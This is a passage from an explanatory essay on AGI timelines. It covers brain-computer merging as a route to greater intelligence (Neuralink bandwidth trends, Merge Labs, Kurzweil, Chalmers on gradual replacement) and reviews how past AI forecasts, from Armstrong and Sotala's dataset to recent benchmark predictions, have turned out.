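| Judgement | Researchers who don't know the author choose AI's proposals as often as their colleagues' | Ratings stay near the bar while scores on checkable tasks keep rising |

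Some of this evidence is already available. Scores were near zero when ARC-AGI-3 launched, which counted against Chollet's opponents, but they then rose quickly, which counted against anyone who expected the gap to last. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks support Marcus's claim so far, since the 80% horizon they imply has grown much more slowly than the 50% one. Testing Sutton and Patel's claim would require following the same agent in the same job for months. Hardly anyone has published such a test, and developers release new models so often that few agents stay in a job unchanged for that long.

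Opponents complain that these critics name a new missing ability whenever AI passes a test. Chollet's principled answer is that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Reaching that point would be convincing evidence that nothing important was missing. But AI could be smarter than humans without meeting this standard, because a system could outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual work and still fail at some odd puzzle that a child finds easy.

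## Merging humans with machines as a route to greater intelligence

Critics think AI lacks judgement, common sense and the ability to learn on the job. People have all three, so some writers expect the first mind beyond the present human level to be a person joined to a computer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He called the work on networks and links "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier route than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind.

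### What counts as merging

People often use "merging" to mean much less than a brain and a computer thinking as one system. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Merge*, a December 2017 essay, that the merge had already begun, since phones tell people what to do and social media determines how they feel. He thought it could eventually mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Hudson (2017) replied the same day, in *We're not in the merge*, that the merge hadn't started.

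If using a phone counts as merging with a machine, the merger has already happened and there is nothing left to forecast. Vinge's own example has the same problem. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. That person is using a tool, because they decide what to ask, send the request and read the answer. In a merged system, the computer would contribute to the person's thinking before they had put anything into words.

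A brain implant doesn't settle the matter either. Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes implants that record from the part of the brain that controls movement. Vance's LIFE cover story, *The Merge*, profiles its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident and now moves a cursor by thinking. The implant restores an ability he had before. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), an article on iXBT, Neuralink has also let a man who can't move or speak give orders to Grok, an AI agent. He silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and states a task, and Grok takes over the computer to do it. This helps him greatly, but he is still using a tool.

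Whole brain emulation would copy a brain into software. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how this could be done by scanning a preserved brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a model and running it. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the model would need a level of detail between the firing of each neuron and the chemistry inside it. The roadmap estimated that this would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, and projected that a $1 million computer would reach the low end in 2019 and the high end in 2044. Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a successful emulation would be a new program, and would not make the person whose brain it copied any smarter.

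### The case for merging

Ray Kurzweil gives the most specific dates. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, would then gain extra layers in the cloud, much as our ancestors gained abilities when their brains grew. His estimates of the gain in intelligence by 2045 range from a millionfold to a billionfold. A millionfold gain is 20 doublings, so if the links first worked in 2035, intelligence would have to double every six months.

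Musk thinks people will fall behind as AI improves because their connection to computers is too slow. In 2017 he said that a person typing on a phone sends about 10 bits a second, while computers can exchange a trillion. He thinks a fast connection would make AI a third layer of the mind, on top of the cortex and the older parts of the brain that drive emotion.

Altman thought merging with machines was probably the best outcome for humanity, because he expected two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict. He has since co-founded Merge Labs to pursue this, and the company has raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

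For merging to take people past the present level of intelligence, four things have to be true:

1. Engineers can make the link between brain and computer wide enough.
2. A wide link adds intelligence, not only faster access to information.
3. The link arrives before stand-alone AI makes it irrelevant.
4. The result is still a human who has become smarter.

### How fast the link is widening

Forecasters can extrapolate trends for this route too. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. In 2022 Anne Urai and colleagues updated the count and found doubling times of about 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for optical imaging, which films neurons as they light up.

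The forecaster also needs a threshold. One candidate is the number of fibres in the corpus callosum, about 200 million, because this bundle joins the two halves of the brain and lets them work together as one mind. Neuralink's implant, by comparison, has 1,024 electrodes.

| Doubling time | Years for a thousandfold increase | Years from 1,024 channels to 200 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.4 years (electrodes, to 2011) | 74 | 130 |
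| 5.2 years (electrodes, 2022 update) | 52 | 91 |
| 1.6 years (optical imaging) | 16 | 28 |

The choice of technology changes the answer by a century. Optical imaging has already recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, but it requires genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull, and few healthy people would accept either. These rates also cover only reading from the brain, while a merged system must also write to it, and writing is less advanced. Neuralink's Blindsight implant is meant to turn a camera's pictures into pulses in the visual cortex, which the patient would see as points of light. Musk said on 3 December that the first human operation was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

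The number of electrodes matters less than how much a person can communicate through them. Neuralink measures this by having participants click on squares in a grid. Picking the right square out of 900 conveys log₂(900), or 9.8 bits. Arbaugh reached 8 bits a second in 2024. In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, which on a 900-square grid would be a little more than one correct click a second. ETV Bharat's Kannada-language report notes that nobody has independently checked the company's claim that this is faster than most able-bodied people can manage.

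Going from 8 to 11.32 bits a second in about two and a half years implies a doubling time of roughly five years, so a thousandfold increase would take about 50. Two record scores make a very weak trend. A stronger reason to doubt that the rate will keep climbing is that the remaining limit may be how quickly a person can choose a square. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's claim that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, so a link with about a thousand electrodes has already caught up with the hand. The latest gain came from better software, which The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* says Neuralink trained on participants' own recordings.

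The number of people with implants has grown less steadily. Neuralink had 3 participants at the end of 2024, 21 in late January 2026 and more than 30 in late November, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The doubling time lengthened from under five months to about a year and a half, or somewhat less if the November count was a few above 30. On the last day of 2025, Musk had promised "high-volume production" for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Regulators and surgeons control how many people can join a trial, so neither rate is a good measure of demand for the implants or of how fast the technology is improving.

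Merge Labs hopes to bypass the electrode trend by using ultrasound, which can reach most of the brain without wires in the tissue, together with proteins that make neural activity easier to detect. Its founders give a resolution of about 100 microns. A cube of cortex that wide holds a few dozen neurons, so the signal would be coarser than an electrode's, though it would cover far more of the brain. Core Memory points out that most of the technology doesn't exist yet in usable form. No gene therapy could yet spread the proteins widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

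### Whether a wider link adds intelligence

Bostrom raised the main objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Healthy people can already get most of what an implant promises by using their eyes, hands and voice. The eyes send about 10 million bits a second to the visual cortex, which is very good at interpreting them. Understanding the information is the slow step, and a faster connection doesn't help with that. He also doubted that one brain could download another's thoughts, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

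Defenders of implants reply that the brain is adaptable. A baby learns to interpret signals from its eyes, so an adult might learn to use signals from a computer. Bostrom answered that if the brain can learn to read an arbitrary new signal, engineers could show it the same signal on a screen and avoid the surgery.

In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister quantified the bottleneck by estimating how much information people's choices convey in activities from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Other activities gave similar rates, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister joked that a Neuralink user might communicate no faster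 than someone on the telephone. By the same measure, one participant who produced 75 words a minute with Neuralink's speech implant conveyed about 6 bits a second.

The figure is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a survey of such estimates, cites 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Using 40 bits a second instead of 10 would make the human side of the link four times as fast, but Musk compares it with a trillion.

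A better reply is that all these rates describe behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, and that nobody has measured it. But he sees no reason to expect it to be thousands of times faster than speech. In his account, a pianist or typist makes a few high-level choices a second, while practised movements, feedback from the senses and the body handle the rest. A high-bandwidth link to the brain could pick up many half-formed thoughts, but it would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected. Somebody would still have to decide which ones to express, and that takes time.

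Jiang's argument is convincing for communication but less so for merging as Kurzweil and Musk imagine it. The two halves of a brain exchange signals without the person consciously choosing each one. If a computer exchanged signals with the cortex in the same way, conscious choice might not limit the exchange.

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, in some people with severe epilepsy. In experiments, one half of these patients' brains often couldn't report what the other half had seen, yet their general intelligence changed little. The bandwidth of a link seems to strongly affect whether two systems act as one mind, but to have much less effect on how intelligent that mind is. Any large gain from linking a brain to a computer would have to come from the computer. Kurzweil's billionfold gain would require a computer already far more capable than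 the brain it was linked to.

Vinge also thought that, although a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, adding a new high-speed path alongside the existing ones would be "vastly more intractable". An adult brain has no region ready to use such a path. He suggested fitting the connections in animal embryos so that the brain could grow around them. If the connections work only when fitted before birth, nobody alive today could merge with a machine, and researchers would have to wait for the first people fitted with them to grow up before knowing whether they were smarter.

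### Which comes first

Even Kurzweil expects AI to match people by 2029, before anyone's brain is connected. The newest AI forecasts leave less time for merging to come first. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of smarter-than-human AI before 2028.

Neuralink's main trial will still be under way then. In late November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start LINK, the kind of trial companies run before applying to sell a device. It will test whether people with the paralysing disease ALS can control computers through a brain implant. Takvim's *Sadece düşünerek bilgisayar kullanacaklar* reports that doctors will follow each patient for about 24 months, so the trial can't finish before the end of 2028 even if every operation happens immediately. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips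 in Human Brain*, adds that the company hasn't announced the trial's size or end date, and that success wouldn't automatically allow sales. An implant to make healthy people smarter would need new hardware and separate trials, and regulators would accept less risk because the recipients would be healthy. Merge Labs also plans to begin with patients, and its co-founder Alex Blania expects its research to take "many years".

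Merging could come before smarter-than-human AI only if AI is late or neurotechnology speeds up dramatically. If a thousandfold wider brain-computer link were enough, and human implants improved as fast as optical imaging has in animals, the link would arrive in about 2042. Surveyed AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by that same year. Both assumptions are generous, and the slower doubling times for electrodes give dates around 2078 and 2100.

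AI might shorten the wait. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says AI will speed up the necessary work in bioengineering, neuroscience and devices, and will interpret the noisy signals. This is plausible, although AI cannot shorten a two-year follow-up. But if engineers need very capable AI to build the link, that AI will exist before any merged human does, which undermines the claim that merging is an alternative route.

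For perhaps 10 or 15 years, teams of people and computers played better chess than either could alone. Vinge proposed in 1993 that tournaments admit such teams, and Garry Kasparov played the first match of this kind in 1998. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an open event against grandmasters who also had machines. People still helped then, mainly by knowing when to distrust a program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. Research and business are less clearly defined than chess, so people may remain useful there for longer, especially if present AI methods lack judgement. But a merged human would face the same problem once the brain no longer improved the computer's decisions.

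### Keeping up

Many supporters of merging humans with machines want it so that people still matter after smarter-than-human AI arrives, and don't claim that merging will come first. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their hold on the world without new technologies besides AI, and predicts that a faster fusion of humans and machines will be one of them. Blania considers a brain interface as important as AGI because it would make AI meaningful to people.

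This goal is easier in one way, since the link can come years after smarter-than-human AI. But the brain has to go on contributing while the machine improves, and simple arithmetic shows how hard that is. Suppose a tenth of the work on a problem has to pass through the brain, which stays at its old speed, and a computer does the rest s times faster than before. The combined system is faster by:

**1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)**

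If the computer becomes 10 times faster, the pair becomes 5.3 times faster. If the computer becomes 1,000 times faster, the pair becomes 9.9 times faster, and its speedup can never exceed 10 times. An AI that doesn't wait for a brain has no such limit. The merged system could keep pace with it only by sending less and less of its work through the brain.

Someone who wants AI to serve human purposes might still accept a slower system in exchange for control over its goals, as a company's owner accepts that the staff know more than he does. But that control may not require an implant, since people can already give instructions by voice. A link that writes to the brain would also give the machine a way to influence its user. Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI but concluded that it wasn't. He worried that it would create a "sinister elite", and that a mind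 built on human instincts for competition might be more dangerous than one designed from scratch.

### Whether the person survives

If the brain ends up doing a tiny share of the thinking, the system may no longer be a human who has become smarter. Philosophers usually approach this by imagining that doctors replace a brain bit by bit. David Chalmers did so in his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". Each month they swap 1% of someone's brain for circuits that do exactly the same job. His argument runs roughly as follows:

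1. Replacing 1% with an exact functional equivalent leaves the same person.
2. If every step leaves the same person, all 100 steps together do.
3. So the person survives with a brain made entirely of circuits.

One worry about gradual replacement is that small changes add up, just as removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap of sand. Chalmers knew this and relied partly on a separate argument about consciousness. If experience faded as the circuits went in, the patient would still say that everything looked as vivid as ever, and would be badly wrong about his own mind while reasoning normally. Chalmers found this implausible. He was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, and thought it safer than making a copy all at once.

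Susan Schneider is more doubtful. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that nobody yet knows whether silicon can support consciousness, so someone who replaced enough of their brain might end up with no experience at all. She also criticises Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information, because a computer could run the same pattern twice, and two people can't both be the original. Even if that view is right, she thinks someone who merged with a machine might not survive as the same person, because a radical enhancement changes the pattern.

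Chalmers's argument offers only limited support for merging. His circuits do the same job as the neurons they replace, so the patient ends up no smarter, whereas merging is supposed to change how the mind works. His first premise doesn't cover steps that add new abilities, so a supporter of merging needs another reason to think people survive them.

Growing up is the best available analogy for gradually enhancing a human mind. An adult thinks very differently from the four-year-old she once was, but hardly anyone says that the child died. Gradual change that preserves memories and plans seems to be enough for a person to survive. However, the child's brain matures into the one that does all of the adult's thinking. After a billionfold gain in intelligence, the original brain, working at its old rate, would do only about a billionth of the thinking. Vinge accepted that the later mind would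 contain everything the earlier one had been, but wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for its earlier self.

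## How dated forecasts have turned out

Someone who predicts when smarter-than-human AI will arrive by extending a curve is making three predictions: how the measured quantity will grow, what AI systems will be able to do at a given level of it, and the arrival date itself. A forecaster can get one right and another wrong. For example, Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well so far, but that doesn't mean human-level AI will arrive when he expected.

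Most of the dates, such as 2045, can't be scored yet because they are still in the future and smarter-than-human AI doesn't exist. The only forecasts that can be scored are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were too early. That will stay true until smarter-than-human AI arrives, however good the other forecasts are. Someone who says every January that it won't arrive that year has been right every time, and will be wrong only in the year it arrives.

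Long-range forecasts on other subjects are hard to score too. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that forecasters often worded their forecasts too vaguely and rarely said how confident they were. He also had no simple baseline for most forecasts, so he couldn't tell whether a correct one had been difficult. In the meantime, people can check forecasts of the measured quantities, forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a year or two, and how forecasters revise their dates.

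### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

The best-known study of old AI forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It started with an existing collection of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s and reduced each of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year. Armstrong and Sotala used the midpoint when a prediction gave a range and the median answer when it came from a group of experts.

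The predictions clustered around a fixed number of years after they were made. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed. They had expected experts to do badly, because people learn to predict well from quick feedback, and nobody gets that about the arrival of AI. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

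Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet column they used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Its label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

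Armstrong then compared the forecasters by field. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were more than 75 years ahead. These differences don't show which group is more accurate. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose a career working on it, so the AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

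The clustering remained after the correction, but it is weaker evidence about human psychology than it looks. Muehlhauser (2016) examined 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same collection and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Many of these people knew each other or read the same things, so the collection contains far fewer than 65 independent opinions.

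### The forecasts people remember

The most quoted early forecasts are unusually bold, and some of the quotations are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists several plain errors in the article, which got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that involve face-to-face contact.

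Other early forecasts were as wrong as their reputation suggests. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is less famous than the quotations but gives a better picture of what the field believed. Of the respondents, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. By 2022, the predictions of the first two groups, 59% of the total, had proved wrong. The typical respondent was too optimistic, but much less so than the quotations suggest. Armstrong and Sotala's method reduces a survey to its median, so these 67 responses counted no more than one person's guess.

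After the early 1970s, few experts published dates. Muehlhauser reports that the collection has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Trend forecasters from those years are hard to compare with other forecasters because almost no one else published individual forecasts.

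### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions about ordinary technology for others to grade them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019. By his own account, in Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct". Outsiders who graded the same book were much less generous:

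| Graded by | Year described | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The first row comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The volunteers' grades for 2009 come from Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil*, and the percentages for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

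Much of the gap comes from wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people wore small iPods pinned to their clothes. He also said that three-dimensional chips were in common use, citing image sensors with stacked circuits. But IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey projecting that such chips would still make up only about 6% of the market in 2015, excluding memory. He rated predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a few years.

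Kurzweil complained that critics pick out the few predictions that failed. This is a fair objection to some reviews, but the volunteers graded every statement. How they divided the text may sometimes have counted against him, because when three statements depend on a fourth that is false, all four count as wrong.

A score of 42% for detailed claims made ten years ahead may be quite good. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but admitted he had no decent way to calculate what score chance would produce. A high score can also mean the predictions were safe. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu attributes the economist Bryan Caplan's perfect record largely to making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

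Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially through both decades, though more slowly than Kurzweil projected. He did much worse at predicting what people would do with it, especially in virtual reality, where graders unanimously rejected several of his predictions for 2019. Some of his predictions were wrong only because they were too early. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted in 2020 that speech recognition and translation apps had recently become about as good as Kurzweil had said they would.

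### Forecasts that could be checked within a few years

Benchmarks give AI forecasters the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought they lacked. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, for June of each year from 2022 to 2025, as he recounts in Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in*. The best score at the time was about 7%, and forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to the level they had expected for June 2025. One forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, said the result was above his 95th percentile.

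Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. AI experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other subjects, expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. General forecasting skill evidently didn't help much. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its standing panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

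Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the median predictions of 421 people on five benchmarks related to AI research. The last column shows the actual gain as a percentage of the predicted gain, so 100% is a perfect forecast.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
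| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too cautious on two and too optimistic on one. The mathematics forecast is impressive because it required predicting a twentyfold increase, but more than half of that gain came from OpenAI's o3 around the time people were making their forecasts.

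*AI 2027* predicted faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for that year and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later raised to about 75%. At a constant 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen in February 2029. At 75%, it would happen in August 2028. But the pace didn't stay constant, and by November 2026 AI's estimated help with research was greater than the scenario had predicted for that date.

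In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, which she later judged too low. She explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the long trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she had gone higher in case the recent trend was faster. She had given only a 20% chance to more than about 40 hours, but by February she guessed that the figure would be over 100. The forecast may never be scored exactly, because METR was already short of tasks that long.

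Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, mentions an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares surveyed experts' predictions with what happened. AI could write simple Python algorithms in 2021, five years sooner than predicted, but it hadn't beaten the best *Angry Birds* players, which experts had expected by 2020, or learned to fold laundry as well as people. Those misses may partly reflect companies' priorities, since far more money went into language models than into *Angry Birds*.

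### How the dates have moved

Most published dates for advanced AI have moved closer in recent years, some of them by decades.

| Forecasters | Event | Earlier medians | Latest median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| The same researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) | 2098 (December 2024) |
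| Metaculus | A "weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus | The first general AI passes all four tests | | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | | 2050 (spring 2026) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 (November 2026) |

The institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel gave that an 80% chance. If we include the other 20%, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until after 2050.

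Part of the 23-year gap between Lifland's date and the panel's comes from different definitions. His milestone covers one occupation, while the panel's covers nearly all office work and limits the cost. Another part comes from timing, because the panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which was Lifland's main reason for changing his mind. The rest is probably disagreement about how quickly an automated researcher would lead to everything else.

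Revisions to a forecast can provide evidence about its accuracy before the event. A forecaster who uses all the available information shouldn't be able to predict the direction of his next revision, because if he could, he would make it now. The surveyed researchers' date for machines doing every task moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years, then by five. Three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers kept being surprised by progress they could have allowed for. The evidence isn't strong, since many of the respondents changed between surveys and the release of ChatGPT accounts for much of the largest move. In 2025 Lifland's dates moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier, as one would expect from someone following noisy evidence closely.

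The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2023, and has since stayed mostly in the early 2030s. The question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so rapid progress in software may no longer move the date much earlier.

### Trends against judgement

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) argued that models are better than expert judgement. Psychologists have good evidence for this in fields such as medicine, where simple formulas often do at least as well as specialists. But those formulas are fitted to many past cases with known outcomes. There are no past arrivals of smarter-than-human AI to fit a formula to, so a person has to choose the quantity to extrapolate, the starting year and the threshold. When he introduced the Kurzweil grades, Armstrong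 similarly argued that the choice of model for unprecedented events depends on expert judgement too.

Cotra's January forecast shows how much depends on the choice of growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. Extending this to the end of 2026 at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about 22 hours. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 45 hours, and one of 89 days gives about 120. Cotra's adjustment for recent progress added only a few hours to the long-run trend, while choosing a different slope from the same data could have added about 100. However, METR didn't publish the two faster rates until later in January, after her forecast. Her earlier biological anchors forecast also went wrong mainly because of a growth rate she had to choose with little data.

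Trend extrapolation has probably done better on short-range questions than the intuitions of people who ignored trends. Surveyed researchers and superforecasters repeatedly underestimated progress, while even the slow METR trend implied enormous growth. But extrapolation didn't help with the MATH benchmark in 2021, because there were very few earlier scores to extrapolate from and the score then jumped.

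Some discoveries also follow no useful trend in their own field. Armstrong and Sotala thought that steady work is much easier to predict than insight, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where it would be very hard to predict when a solution would come. They suggested that its age made an early solution unlikely. Alpöge and Claude's proof came 14 years later. Someone watching AI get better at mathematics would have had a better chance of anticipating it than someone watching the history of the problem.

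A fair comparison would require trend forecasters and experts to answer the same question on the same day, with probabilities instead of single dates. The trend forecasters would have to fix their formula and starting year in advance, so that they couldn't later choose the slope that fitted best. Someone would also have to keep every forecast, including dull and abandoned ones. Otherwise the comparison depends on which forecasts people remember. They tend to remember Minsky's disputed quotation as a failure of experts and Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 as a success for trends. Good's guess of 1978 and Kurzweil's prediction of virtual-reality phone calls would support the opposite conclusion about as well.
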